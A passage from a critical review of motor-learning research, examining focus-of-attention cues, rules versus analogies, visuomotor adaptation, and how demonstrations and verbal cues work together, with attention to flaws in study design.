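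An external focus may help endurance in a different way. In *The positive impacts of external focus of attention on performance* (Daou, Gannon and colleagues, 2026), 60 active young people held a wall-sit, with the back against a wall and the knees bent at a right angle, for as long as they could. They lasted longer with an external focus. Muscle activity, muscle oxygen and a measure of physiological fatigue did not differ, but people found the exercise less hard and less unpleasant, so they may just have tolerated it for longer.

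Low muscle activity is also not always the goal. Daou and colleagues cite an eight-week weight-training study in which untrained people who concentrated on contracting their biceps gained more biceps muscle than people with an external focus. The thigh muscles showed no such difference.

Another prediction is that conscious control reduces useful variation, in which one joint's movement makes up for another's. In a second dart experiment, Lohse and colleagues found that the shoulder, elbow and wrist compensated for one another less with an internal focus. Fietzer and colleagues asked people to hop on the spot on one leg, and found that with an external focus, more of the variation in their joints cancelled out instead of disturbing the hop. In a standing long jump, Vidal and colleagues found that people with an internal focus relied mainly on their knees and jumped less far, while those with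 an external focus used their knees and ankles together. But when Mazza and colleagues tested the same jump, the instructions made no difference to the distance.

Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the evidence generally supports the constrained action hypothesis. This conclusion seems fair for pressing, pulling and throwing, where participants often achieved an equal or better result with less effort. The experiments were too varied to pool, and it is hard to judge whether a change in a joint angle is good or bad unless the result of the movement also changes.

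### Tasks in which an internal focus did better

Gottwald and colleagues made the most deliberate attempt to reverse the effect, in experiments where the feel of the limb mattered more than usual. In the first experiment that Gottwald, Owen and colleagues (2020) report in *An internal focus of attention is optimal when congruent with afferent proprioceptive task information*, 40 right-handed people slid a pen across a tablet to move a cursor to a target 20 cm away. A shield hid the hand. The movement had to take between 400 and 500 milliseconds, and a score appeared after each attempt. Half focused on "the fluid motion of their hand" and half on the fluid motion of the pen, with a reminder every ten attempts. They made 90 practice movements, then 30 without reminders and another 30 to targets 25 cm away.

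The people who focused on the hand made smaller errors in movement length. This advantage persisted in the later experiments, without vision and with a weighted leg, and was larger when the feel of the limb mattered more, as the researchers had predicted.

The external focus in the first experiment was on the pen, which moves with the hand and is about as close to the body as an external focus can be. This limits what the experiment can show about external focus in general. McNevin and colleagues had found that a near focus was the least effective kind, and the kayakers did worse with one than with no instruction. A focus on the cursor or the target would have been a more demanding comparison for the internal focus.

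A 2026 experiment in *Perceptual and Motor Skills* used a cursor to study visuomotor adaptation, in which people adjust their movements after the usual relation between what they do and what they see has changed. A conference abstract on an earlier version, *An external focus of attention does not always benefit motor learning*, describes the task. People reached towards targets in a virtual environment while a cursor showed where the hand was. After 48 ordinary reaches, the cursor moved 40° clockwise of the hand for 160 reaches, so people had to reach counterclockwise of the target to hit it. Another 24 reaches without the cursor measured how far people had learned to aim away from the target deliberately. One group was told to attend to the path of the hand, another to the path of the cursor, and a third had no instruction.

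In the 2026 experiment, people who attended to the hand corrected for 33.4° of the 40° rotation, and those who attended to the cursor corrected for 31.4°. The uninstructed group corrected for 32.7°, which did not differ significantly from either, and all three groups performed alike in later tests. A 2° difference that did not last is not a good reason to recommend an internal focus. The result counts more strongly against the claim that an external focus always helps, because the cursor was clearly an effect of the movement, at some distance from the hand, and attending to it brought no benefit.

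### Missing control groups

Without the uninstructed group, the cursor experiment would have seemed to show a clear advantage for the internal focus. That group's results leave open whether attention to the hand helped, attention to the cursor hindered, or both had a small effect. Many experiments in this field can't show whether an instruction helped or hindered because they compare only the two instructions. These include the second 1998 experiment and the first by Gottwald and colleagues. McNevin and colleagues refer to a control group, but they told its members to focus on their feet.

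If an internal focus does harm, coaches should stop mentioning the body. If it does nothing and an external focus helps, coaches who mention the body only miss a chance to help. Sometimes it may be better to give neither instruction. In a study by Arruda and colleagues, which Hawkins and colleagues review, skilled volleyball players set the ball less accurately with either instruction than with none.

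Some of the better-designed experiments suggest that the external cue makes the difference. On the ski simulator, the internal-focus group did about as well as the uninstructed one. A Human Kinetics book excerpt, *mentally perform a movement first for more effective learning*, describes an experiment with four groups, one of which did a distracting "shadowing" task (shadowing normally means repeating aloud the words one hears). The external-focus group learned more than the others, and the internal-focus and control groups again did equally well. If an external cue worked only by keeping people from thinking about their bodies, any distraction should have worked as well.

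An uninstructed group has weaknesses too, because the experimenter doesn't know what its members attend to, and they have one fewer thing to remember than everyone else. *Reaching with a neutral focus of attention does not impact visuomotor adaptation* addresses the second problem for the cursor task. In that experiment, 24 people who focused on the handle they were holding adapted no differently from 33 people without instructions, so having something to attend to apparently neither helped nor hindered them.

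### Did the learners do as they were told?

Only 12 of the 36 experiments that Hawkins and colleagues reviewed checked whether people followed the focus instruction. Six used rating scales, four used questionnaires, one used interviews and one asked people to recall what they had focused on. All of these methods rely on people noticing their own attention, remembering it and reporting it honestly to the person who gave the instruction.

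Participants who don't follow their instructions can hide much of the effect. Suppose an external focus improves a score by an amount d over an internal one, and that 30 per cent of each group do what the other group was told. The external-focus group then gains 0.7d on average and the internal-focus group 0.3d, so the measured difference is 0.4d, less than half the real one. This may be why some experiments found no effect. But the same explanation could be offered for any disappointing result, so it is convincing only when someone has checked whether participants followed their instructions.

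Excluding people who didn't comply creates a different problem, because it can undo the similarity between groups that random assignment produces. The 2026 cursor study excluded 50 of its 147 participants, 18 of them for not following the focus instruction. People who find it hard to think about their hand while aiming at a target may also be worse at the task. If they are removed from the internal-focus group, its average goes up for a reason unrelated to the instruction. The uninstructed group can't lose anyone this way, because its members had no instruction to follow. This is a serious concern when a third of the participants were excluded and the difference was only 2°.

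Researchers could report results both for everyone assigned to each instruction and for only those who followed it. Coaches need the first result because their players will also ignore some instructions. The second tests the theories more directly, provided the exclusions have not made the groups too different.

### Cues that say different things

"Foot" and "wheels" made a good comparison because the rest of the sentence stayed the same. Many later experiments have been less careful. In a study by Moore and colleagues, also included in the review by Hawkins and colleagues, the aim was to get recreational runners to land with a flatter foot. The internal instruction was "run with a flat foot" and the external one was "run quietly". Unsurprisingly, the runners' feet landed flatter with the internal instruction, since it described exactly what the experimenters wanted, while runners given the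 external one had to work out how to make less noise. The external instruction produced more knee bend.

The wall-sit experiment has a similar flaw, this time favouring the external focus. In the internal condition, people were told to "mentally focus" on keeping their thighs parallel to the floor. In the external condition, they were told to "visually focus" on a strip of tape at knee height. The tape gave them something to look at and a visible mark for keeping their position, and either could have helped them last longer.

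Hohagen and Immerz mention a more general version of this objection, that external cues may do better because they tend to direct people to information relevant to the task, while internal cues often name something irrelevant. Cues for musicians can also be hard to sort into two kinds. Hohagen and Immerz collected 53 instructions from 15 experiments on musicians and needed nine categories, including sound and vision as well as the body. Neither an internal nor an external focus was consistently better.

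Relevance would explain why "flat foot" worked better than "run quietly" at the ankle, and perhaps why low-skill golfers gained little from hearing that the ball should go near the target. It less easily explains the results for the wheels and the feet, where both instructions called for the same push at the same moment. Feng and colleagues also found no consistent relation in the dart studies between the content of the cues and which focus worked better. A fairer test would give each group several cues, matched for how informative they are, and have people who don't know the hypothesis rate the match beforehand.

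## Experiments on stated rules, analogies and strategies

Coaches rarely give just one cue, such as "wheels". They also give rules about grip, stance and timing, because they expect learners to succeed sooner with them. Masters and others object that a skill learned from rules suffers when the learner is under pressure or has a second task to do. A stronger objection is that rules block implicit learning, so the learner misses improvements that practice would otherwise have brought. These three claims are independent, and researchers have mostly tested them in separate experiments.

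### Putting for money

Masters tested the claim about fragility in 1992 with 40 people new to golf putting. They hit 100 putts a day up a slope at a hole 1.5 m away. One group of eight read detailed instructions from coaching books before each of the first four sessions. Two other groups had no instructions and had to call out a random letter every time a metronome clicked, which Masters hoped would keep them too busy to work out rules. The last two groups putted without instructions or the letter task.

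On the fifth day nobody read instructions or called out letters, and Masters put the readers, one of the letter groups and one of the uninstructed groups under stress. He told them that a golf expert would judge them from behind a one-way mirror and that their £12 fee could rise to £15 or fall to £1, though everyone got £12 in the end. The expert could leave by a hidden exit, and a recording of his coughs made it seem that he was still there.

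Afterwards the readers wrote down the most rules about putting and the letter groups wrote down very few. The letter group under stress holed more putts than the day before and improved as much as the letter group that wasn't under stress. The readers holed fewer putts than the day before, and so did the uninstructed people under stress, who had presumably worked out some rules for themselves, as reinvestment theory would suggest. The two groups declined by about the same amount, although the uninstructed people had written down fewer rules.

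The evidence was weaker than its later influence might suggest. The two groups that got worse under stress differed clearly from the three that improved, but neither of the two declines was significant on its own. The stress was also mild and raised heart rates by only three to four beats a minute.

The letter groups also had an easier job on the fifth day, because they no longer had to call out letters, and that could have hidden any harm from stress. Mullen, Hardy and Jones (1996), in *Knowledge and conscious control of motor actions under stress*, repeated the experiment with 32 people and added a group that had to keep calling out letters during the stress session. They expected this group to do as badly as the people who had learned from rules, which would have contradicted Masters, but both letter groups kept improving under stress and the rules group did not. The groups were still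 tiny, but the replication is stronger evidence because the researchers expected it to fail.

### One image instead of a list

Calling out letters is an impractical way to teach golf, and it generally lowered scores during practice in Masters's experiment. *Re-examining verbal instructions* explains that Masters proposed coaching by analogy in 2000 because coaches needed a method that was easier to use.

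Liao and Masters (2001), in *Analogy learning*, taught novices a topspin forehand in table tennis. One group learned from explicit rules, another practised while calling out random letters, and a third was told to move the bat as if along the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle. The analogy and letter groups picked up fewer rules than the rules group. Adding a second task harmed the rules group's strokes more than the other groups'. In a second experiment, the rules group performed worse under stress and when trying to suppress their thoughts, but neither affected the analogy group.

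The analogy may have made it harder for players to judge their own play. In the rules group, people's sense of how well they were playing matched their actual performance, but in the analogy group the two were unrelated. A player who will have to practise alone might reasonably prefer to be able to make that judgement.

Later trials gave the claim about fragility less support. Kal, Prosée and colleagues (2018), in *Does implicit motor learning lead to greater automatization of motor skills*, reviewed 25 trials with 1,040 participants. The trials contained 39 comparisons between more implicit and more explicit teaching, and each ended with a dual-task test. The implicit methods included analogies, an external focus, a second task during practice, and errorless learning, in which people begin with a very easy version of the task, such as a short putt, so that they seldom miss and have little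 reason to look for rules.

Most comparisons showed no difference. In nine comparisons, the implicit group stated fewer rules and also coped better with the second task on at least one measure. The explicit group coped better in two. The count of nine rises to 15 if it includes comparisons in which the implicit group did better but either did not state fewer rules or nobody checked how many it could state.

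Thirteen of the comparisons involved an analogy. Five favoured the analogy, two favoured rules and six showed no difference. Both results favouring rules came from a single balance experiment, in which the analogy group also balanced worse without a second task. The six that showed no difference include both tests in *Table tennis performance following explicit and analogy learning over 10,000 repetitions* (Koedijker, Oudejans and Beek, 2008). That study was much longer than most, with strokes spread over six weekly sessions.

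Yet the analogy group could state fewer rules than the explicit group, as Masters had intended, in all 12 comparisons that checked this. If stated rules made a skill fragile, having fewer of them should have helped more often than it did.

The trials averaged 14 people per group, so many of them could have missed a real benefit. In several comparisons, the group that coped better with the second task was also more skilled without it, which may explain some of the benefits that were found. The reviewers could work out how much the second task had suffered in only one trial. In the others, learners who seemed to putt well while counting may have neglected the counting. Kal and colleagues conclude that implicit learning has a small positive effect on automaticity, but they rate the evidence as weak, mainly because the trials reported too little about their methods. They did not review performance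 under pressure, so the putting experiments remain the better evidence for that part of the claim.

### Describing a skill before performing it

In 2008 Flegal and Anderson showed that describing a skill can disrupt it, even without pressure or a second task. Golfers practiced a putting task until they reached a set standard. Some then described in detail what they had been doing, while others did an unrelated verbal task, and everyone putted again. Among the more skilled golfers, those who had described their putting found it harder to reach the standard again. The less skilled golfers showed no such effect.

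The golfers finished talking before they putted, so talking could not have taken attention away from the stroke. Flegal and Anderson suggested that describing a movement competes with the memory that controls it. Their result is a good reason not to ask a player to explain the stroke just before an important putt. It is weaker evidence about teaching with rules, because the golfers had already learned the task and chose the words themselves.

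Skilled players can also benefit from rules when they have time to practise with them. *Effects of instructions on performance outcome and movement patterns* reports three table tennis studies. In the first two, novices taught by analogy did better than novices taught by rules, either in hitting or in tests of transfer and decision-making. In the third, junior national players hit better after practising with rules. Perhaps the juniors already had a good forehand and needed information to refine it, whereas beginners needed a rough idea of the whole stroke.

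The choice of analogy matters too. Nazari Kakvandi, Ramezanzade and Kordi (2026), in *Comparing the effects of analogical instruction with internal and external focus*, describe several studies in which analogies did not work better. High jumpers performed no better with an analogy than with explicit instructions, although their technique was more efficient. In a drawing task, explicit instructions worked better on some measures of the movement. "Swing like a pendulum" describes a putt quite well, but many movements have no obvious analogy.

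### A trial in children with developmental coordination disorder

Developmental coordination disorder makes it unusually hard for a child to learn and coordinate movements. Many children with the disorder also have poor working memory, so a single image might suit them better than a list of rules. Nazari Kakvandi and colleagues tested this with 60 children aged 7 to 9 in Tehran, in five groups of 12.

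The children putted from 5 m, 180 times over three sessions, and heard a script before every ten putts. The analogy group was told that the stroke was like the pendulum of a grandfather clock. The external-focus group was told to watch the path of the putter, and the internal-focus group was told to think about their hands. A fourth group heard both the pendulum analogy and the external cue, and a fifth was told only to try to get the ball into the hole. Three days later the children putted again from 5 m, then from 5.5 m, and then while counting high-pitched tones.

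| Average distance from the hole (cm) | From 5.5 m | While counting tones |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy and external focus | 49.5 | 49.7 |
| Analogy | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| External focus | 52.2 | 51.8 |
| Internal focus | 55.9 | 56.1 |
| No cue | 61.4 | 61.8 |

The first three groups did significantly better than the internal-focus group on both of these tests. The paper's abstract reports the same for retention, but the analogy group's advantage over the internal-focus group was not significant (p = 0.067) on the test from 5 m three days after practice. Combining the analogy with the external cue was not significantly better than using either alone.

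Nazari Kakvandi and colleagues interpret the tone-counting results as a sign of more automatic movement, but the children putted about as well while counting as they did from 5.5 m without counting. If both tests used the same distance (the paper gives both 5 m and 5.5 m for the counting test), counting made hardly any difference to any group. The children given the better cues may simply have been better at putting. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the group without a cue practised at all, so that group's poor scores are hard to interpret. The internal-focus group heard one cue about the hands and no list of rules, so the trial is better evidence about focus than about rules.

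### The tone of an instruction

In 2014 Hooyman and colleagues found that people learned a modified cricket bowl better from instructions that supported their autonomy than from controlling ones, as OPTIMAL theory predicts. But only the autonomy-supportive instructions included an analogy, which may explain some or all of the benefit.

In *Autonomy-supportive instructional language does not enhance skill acquisition*, St. Germain, McKay and colleagues removed the analogy, tested many more people, and preregistered the experiment by recording their plan before collecting data. They asked 156 students to stack 12 cups into pyramids and take them down again as fast as possible. Both groups learned to work from left to right, but one group heard a recording in which this "might be helpful" and the other heard one that included "do what I tell you to do." The students heard their recording three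 times during 30 practice attempts.

A day later the autonomy-supportive group took 9.86 seconds on average and the controlling group 10.04, a difference that was not significant (d = 0.16, where d is an effect size much like g). The students who heard the gentler recording felt slightly more autonomous, so the wording did have some effect. The experiment makes a benefit larger than about d = 0.43 unlikely but can't exclude a small one. St. Germain and colleagues think the analogy is the main reason for the earlier result. That is plausible, but Hooyman and colleagues also had only 16 people per group.

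### Do rules bring early success?

In 1997 Wulf and Weigelt told learners on the ski simulator to push on the platform only after it had passed the centre of the track, as skilled performers do. Shea and Wulf (1999) report that these instructions made learning worse than no instructions, so a correct rule does not always help someone who is trying to follow it. They call the instructions body-related, so the constrained action hypothesis can explain the result as well as reinvestment theory can.

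Masters's practice scores also support this. In the first session, the people who had read putting instructions did almost as badly as those who were calling out letters. They improved sharply in the second session, but only to about the level of the uninstructed groups. Acting on the instructions probably took up attention at first.

Any early advantage from learning rules also seems to disappear by the end of practice. The review by Kal and colleagues reports results for 32 of its comparisons on tests with no second task. The groups did equally well in 25, the implicit group did better in five, and the explicit group did better in two.

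In some tasks, however, a rule brings success on the next attempt. In *An implicit plan overrides an explicit strategy during visuomotor adaptation* (Mazzoni and Krakauer, 2006), people moved a cursor with their wrist towards targets spaced 45° apart in a ring. The experimenters then rotated the cursor's path, as in the cursor experiments on focus, but this time by 45° counterclockwise. They told one group exactly what the rotation was and how to cancel it by aiming at the next target clockwise. This group hit the right target almost at once.

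The difference probably depends on what people had to do to follow the rule. The people with the cursor already knew how to move towards a target and only needed to know which one to choose. The learners on the ski simulator needed a pattern of coordination they didn't yet have, and knowing the principle did not give it to them. *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment* similarly distinguishes explicit processes, which deal with reaching the goal, from implicit ones, which deal with carrying out the chosen movement.

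### Why the successful strategy began to fail

As the experiment went on, Mazzoni and Krakauer's participants began to miss by increasing amounts, even though they knew the correct rule. The cursor drifted clockwise, past the real target and towards the neighbouring target they were aiming at.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. All angles are in degrees clockwise from the real target. The hand's direction is the aim plus any implicit change, and the cursor's direction is the hand's direction minus 45.

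| | Aim | Implicit change | Hand | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy, first attempt | 45 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Strategy, later | 45 | 15 | 60 | 15 |
| No strategy, first attempt | 0 | 0 | 0 | −45 |
| No strategy, later | 0 | 15 | 15 | −30 |

On the first attempt with the strategy, the cursor hits the target but lands 45° away from where the person aimed. Implicit adaptation responds to that discrepancy by turning the hand further clockwise. This change would bring the cursor closer to the target if the person were not using a strategy, but here it pushes the cursor off a target the person was already hitting.

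In *Flexible Cognitive Strategies during Motor Learning*, Taylor and Ivry (2011) extended the practice and found that participants eventually changed their strategy to correct for the drift. In the example, moving the aim back from 45° to 30° would bring the cursor to the target again.

### Measuring the strategy separately

In 2014 Taylor, Krakauer and Ivry found a way to measure both explicit and implicit learning throughout practice. Before each reach, participants looked at numbers arranged around the target and said which one they were aiming at. The experimenters subtracted this stated aim from the hand's actual direction and counted the difference as implicit change. If someone names the number at 30° and the hand goes to 42°, the implicit change is 12°. *Individual differences in explicit and implicit visuomotor learning and working memory capacity* used the same method, with numbers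 every 5° and 200 reaches under a 45° rotation.

Taylor and his co-authors found that stated aims changed quickly, with large jumps at first and smaller ones later, as people searched for an answer. The implicit part of learning grew slowly and steadily. People used strategies even when nobody had told them to, so an uninstructed group in this kind of experiment still has rules of its own. Instruction sped up early learning slightly and had only a subtle effect on the implicit part.

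The method relies on people reporting their aim accurately, and asking them to report it may encourage them to think about strategy. It also treats the aim as entirely explicit. *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* argues that the choice of where to aim also has an implicit part. The researchers increased the rotation by only half a degree per reach and delayed the feedback by 1.5 seconds, to make both deliberate aiming and the usual implicit adaptation difficult.

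### Do rules block implicit learning?

The drift in Mazzoni and Krakauer's experiment is strong evidence that the rule did not completely block implicit learning. If it had, people with the strategy would have gone on hitting the target. According to *Understanding implicit and explicit sensorimotor learning through neural dynamics*, they showed as much implicit learning as people without the strategy.

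Rules may still reduce implicit learning. The same review describes an experiment by Benson and colleagues in which people who used a strategy showed less of it. *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* proposes that strategy and implicit adaptation both respond to errors in the task, so a strategy that removes the error leaves less for implicit adaptation to learn from. The guide has a similar effect in the two-cue model of dependence. But missing the target can't be the only signal for implicit adaptation, because the people who hit the target at once still drifted.

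Without a strategy, implicit learning may not correct the whole error. Wilterson and Taylor (2021), in *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, trained people for five days to see whether implicit adaptation would eventually replace deliberate aiming, but it still levelled off. Wang, Bao and Tays (2019) tested a 30° rotation in *Lack of generalization between explicit and implicit visuomotor learning*. People who were told that a strategy they had already practised would work again started better, but they still had to adapt gradually.

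In these tasks, people adjust a movement they can already make. Someone learning a golf swing or a forehand has to learn a new movement, and rules might interfere more with that. Trials in sport can't yet show whether they do, because researchers count the rules learners can state afterwards but have no equivalent of the stated aim, which would let them subtract the strategy and measure the remaining learning.

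## Experiments that combine words with demonstration

Coaches usually demonstrate a stroke a few times while they talk, which makes the effect of their words harder to interpret. "Watch the racket" can only help by telling learners where to look during the demonstration, whereas "finish with the racket above your shoulder" might help just as much if they never saw the stroke.

### What a demonstration shows and what words can add

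A demonstration conveys relative motion well, meaning how body parts move in relation to one another and to the surroundings. In a throw, the hip, shoulder, elbow and wrist start at different moments and travel at different speeds. A sentence describing all of this would be useless to a beginner, but viewers pick up the pattern easily. *Observational modeling effects for movement dynamics and movement outcome measures* (Ashford, Bennett and Davids, 2006) cites research from the 1970s showing that people mainly use relative motion to recognise activities such as walking and cycling.

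Learners may not need to see a full demonstration. The KIN377 Course Website, a university teaching resource on motor learning, describes two experiments on kicking. In one, moving points of light changed learners' coordination as much as a full video did. In the other, people who saw only a skilled kicker's toe coordinated their hip and knee better than people who saw the whole leg.

A demonstration also shows the order and timing of the steps and what they achieve. This matters most when the steps are hard to describe. In Roshal's 1949 research on knots, a demonstration improved results by 1.09 standard deviations for a bowline and by 3.80 for a sheet bend.

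A demonstration can't show which features of a movement matter. If a tennis player hits a forehand with the elbow bent, a beginner can't tell whether the bend is essential or just that player's habit. A coach can explain that the elbow angle can vary as long as the racket meets the ball squarely. The coach can also state a goal that the viewer might miss, such as keeping the opponent at the back of the court. Without this help, viewers decide for themselves what to copy. *Influence of Cueing Strategies on Gaze Behavior During Observational Learning* (Coker, 2019) cites an experiment in which people watched a cricketer's whole body but reproduced only the motion of the bowling arm.

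Seeing the steps also makes them easier to remember. *Action-Based Encoding Improves Instruction Following in Children and Adolescents* describes experiments in which people recalled a list of actions better when they saw the actions as well as heard them named. Even a silent video worked better than spoken instructions. However, these experiments tested memory for the steps, and remembering the steps of a serve doesn't guarantee that a learner can perform it well.

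Two studies outside motor learning bear on the same contrast. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers and colleagues, 2023) asked people to teach one another concepts based on features such as shape and colour, either in words or by giving examples. Words worked better for complex concepts, because teachers could state a rule that learners otherwise had to infer. *The Double-Edged Sword of Pedagogy* (Bonawitz and colleagues, 2011) gave preschool children a toy with several hidden functions. When an adult deliberately taught them one function, the children explored less and discovered fewer of the others than children who had not been taught. Both tasks differ from learning a motor skill. People can apply the rule for a concept as soon as they know it, but they can't hit a good forehand just by knowing how, and the children had to find the toy's functions, not practise a difficult movement. Still, the second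 study raises the question of whether showing learners one good technique stops them from looking for another.

### Better form without better results

Ashford and colleagues pooled 64 studies to compare practice with a demonstration to practice alone. Demonstrations improved movement form by 0.77 standard deviations, but outcomes such as speed or accuracy by only 0.17. The benefit also depended on the task.

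| Benefit of demonstration, in standard deviations | Form | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Serial tasks (different movements in a set order) | 1.62 | 0.61 |
| Continuous tasks (the same movement repeated, as on a ski simulator) | 1.01 | 0.51 |
| Discrete tasks (one movement, such as a free throw) | 0.56 | 0.10 |

The figure of 1.62 is very uncertain because it comes from only three estimates, after the reviewers excluded four others as outliers. The gap between form and outcome is more convincing because it appears for every type of task. However, all the estimates come from the practice phase, because too few studies included a retention test. The table therefore shows how demonstrations affect performance during practice, but not how much of that effect lasts.

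Ashford and colleagues suggest that the gap depends on how many ways there are to succeed. A six-part sequence must be done in the right order, so copying the model improves the score. Many different throwing movements can put a basketball through the hoop, and a beginner who adopts the model's movement may give up one that was working equally well.

*Specificity of task constraints and effects of visual demonstrations and verbal instructions* (Al-Abood, Davids and Bennett, 2001) compared demonstration with verbal instruction. Fifteen people made 100 practice attempts at an aiming task and 20 more in a retention test. One group watched a model from time to time, another received verbal instructions to use the model's movement pattern, and a third had no help. The group that watched the model came closest to the model's coordination pattern, but the groups did not differ in accuracy. With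 about five people per group, the experiment could have missed even a large difference in accuracy. No group received both words and demonstration.

In golf putting, copying an expert's movement can conflict with the goal of holing the ball. Bieńkiewicz, Bringoux and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Being a Copycat*, recorded a professional's putts and turned the changing speed of the club into a "whoosh" for one group of novices and a moving light for another. The novices heard or watched this guide once and then tried to putt in time with it. A third group practised without a guide. After eight sessions over four weeks and a two-week break, the groups did not differ significantly in how many putts they holed without the guide, or on putts from new distances.

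In that experiment, the speed of the club at impact explained 82 per cent of the variation in how far the ball went. A novice who gets this speed right can therefore hole a putt with a rhythm quite unlike the professional's. But a novice who copies the professional's speed exactly and strikes the ball off-centre will leave the putt short, because that speed suits a ball struck with the centre of the putter face. This novice would have to swing harder than the professional to reach the hole. Bieńkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not allow for differences between learners.

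### Adding words to a model

In most of the early experiments, adding words to a demonstration helped. According to Coker's summary, Roach and Burwitz found in 1986 that people learning to bat in cricket developed better form and accuracy with a model and verbal cues than with a model alone. In 1990 McCullagh, Stiehl and Weiss found a similar advantage for form.

In 1987 Weiss and Klint found that children performed a sequence of movements better if they rehearsed the steps verbally as well as watching a model. They concluded that rehearsal helped children attend to the relevant parts of the task and remember their order. These are two different benefits, because a child who has watched every step closely may still forget which comes fourth. Saying the steps aloud would help with that even if it didn't change where the child looked.

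Janelle and colleagues (2003) added cues to a video of a soccer pass. Some learners saw highlights over the important parts of the movement, and one group also heard verbal cues. That group passed more accurately, more consistently and with better form than five other groups, including one that saw the highlights without hearing the cues. So words helped even when the video already marked where to look. The words may have added information, or learners may have ignored the highlights until someone mentioned them. The researchers did not record eye movements and acknowledged that they could only infer what learners had attended to.

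Later results from schools and universities are less favourable. Han, Syed Ali and Ji (2022), in *Use of Observational Learning to Promote Motor Skill Learning in Physical Education*, found seven studies that they classed as comparing observation with and without verbal cues. Three favoured the cues, three favoured leaving them out, and one found no difference.

Two of those studies, however, did not isolate the effect of words. In a golf study by Austin, 10 students watched an expert without verbal cues, while another 10 heard cues without seeing a model. The first group swung better, which is evidence that showing worked better than telling, but Han and colleagues counted it as evidence against adding cues to a demonstration. In a basketball study they counted in favour of cues, one group watched videos of themselves and answered a teacher's questions, while the other did neither, so either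 the videos or the questions could explain the improvement. Without these two studies, the count is two in favour, two against and one with no difference. Han and colleagues did not summarise retention, so the count does not show whether any benefit lasted.

### Where people look

An experiment could separate the two ways in which words might help by using four groups, who receive a demonstration, words, both or neither. Suppose, with invented scores, that people average 40 points with neither, 50 with words and 60 with a demonstration. If words simply add information, they should be worth about 10 points whether or not people see the model, so the group with both should score about 70. If words also direct observation, they should be worth more when there is something to observe. The quantity to test is

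(both − demonstration) − (words − neither)

which is zero if the group with both scores 70, and 15 if it scores 85.

Even a clear positive result would not show that the words directed learners' attention. A beginner may not know what "open the racket face" means before seeing it, so the demonstration could make the words useful without any change in attention. A result below zero could mean only that the words repeated what people could already see. Experimenters therefore also need to measure where people look.

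Coker did this with 55 students who had little or no experience of tennis. They watched a video of four players hitting forehands, expecting to have to hit some themselves. Students given no cue spent 22 per cent of the time looking at the player's arm and 13 per cent looking at the racket. Colouring the racket pink made no difference. Students who were also told to focus on the racket, and that it was the most important thing to watch, looked at it for 20 per cent of the time. That is about half as much again as with no cue, but with 10 or 11 people in each group the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). A similar instruction about the arm had no clear effect, perhaps because people were already watching the arm.

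Coker's experiment is a fairly pure test of directing attention, because the instructions didn't explain how to swing. But the participants didn't hit a ball, so the experiment can't show whether looking at the racket would have helped.

In *Effect of verbal instructions and image size on visual search strategies* (2001), Al-Abood, Bennett and colleagues had 16 novices watch a skilled basketball player take six free throws and then try some themselves. They told half the novices to attend to the player's form and the other half to attend to the effects of the movement, such as the ball's path to the basket. The second group spent more time looking away from the player's body and improved its scores significantly. The researchers call both instructions external, presumably because neither directed the novices' attention to their own bodies.

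These results fit the idea that words work by directing what learners watch, but an instruction about the ball's path also tells them what to aim for. They may have looked at the ball because the instruction helped them understand the task, and scored more for the same reason. The experiment had no group that watched without instructions, so it can't show whether attending to the ball helped or attending to form did harm.

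In *Looking to Learn*, D'Innocenzo, Gonzalez and colleagues (2016) directed people's gaze without words. They showed a silent video of ten golf swings to 14 novices. Half of the novices saw patches of colour appear briefly over the ball and key parts of the golfer's body as he set up. Another seven people watched a film about the history of golf. The viewers who saw the patches looked at the marked areas 40 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for those who saw the plain video.

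Coaches then rated everyone's form. Only the people who had seen the patches had improved significantly straight after the video. A week later, those who had seen the plain video had caught up and were slightly, though not significantly, ahead. The patches apparently helped people learn faster but not better, which might still be useful to a coach with little time. However, each group had only seven people, and the study did not measure where the ball went.

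Frenkel-Toledo, Einat and Kozol (2020), in *The Effects of Instruction Manipulation on Motor Performance Following Action Observation*, cite mixed evidence on whether people benefit more from a demonstration when they attend closely to it. Bek and colleagues found that people told to attend closely to a hand movement copied its speed, size and duration more accurately than people not given that instruction. The instruction contained no information about the movement, so it must have changed how people watched or how hard they tried. But Mattar and Gribble found that doing arithmetic while watching someone move did not reduce what people learned. Viewers may learn part of a movement without deliberate attention, and directing their attention should matter less for that part.

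Frenkel-Toledo and colleagues showed 48 people a video of someone reaching for lighted buttons in a fixed order. One group only watched, one was told to learn the order, and one was also told to imagine making the movements. All three groups were faster afterwards, and neither instruction worked better than watching alone. By the next day, only the group that had watched without instructions had improved further. This is weak evidence against directing attention, because everyone had already practised the sequence 20 times before the video and no group practised without watching. The demonstration may therefore have added very little, in which case instructions could hardly have improved its effect.

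### A movement that nobody could already do

Hodges and Franks studied how people learn to move both arms back and forth with one arm a quarter of a cycle behind the other, a skill that is new to almost everyone. Most people can move their arms together (in-phase) or in opposite directions (anti-phase), but the quarter-cycle lag is much harder. Learners saw the result on a screen, where correct movement produced a circle.

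The geometry is simple if one arm controls a dot's horizontal position, x = cos t, and the other its vertical position, y = cos(t − φ), where φ is the lag between the arms:

- With no lag, y = x, and the dot moves along a diagonal line.
- With a lag of 180°, y = −x, and it moves along the other diagonal.
- With a lag of 90°, y = sin t, so x² + y² = 1, which is a circle.

In *Attention focusing instructions and coordination bias* (2000), Hodges and Franks found that people who watched a demonstration without instructions learned more slowly than the three other groups and made the most errors in the retention test. Two of those groups saw the same demonstration but were also told to attend either to the screen or to how their arm movements related to it. The third had only the screen. The result is surprising because the circle tells learners whether they have succeeded but not how to move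 their arms, so a demonstration should have helped.

The words may only have undone harm from the demonstration, so the result is not necessarily strong support for adding words to a demonstration. Hodges reports in a 2001 thesis, *The role of instructions and demonstrations in learning a coordination skill*, that people without instructions did as well as those who were attending to the screen. Watching someone else's arms may have made learners think about their own, and the instruction may have turned their attention back to the circle.

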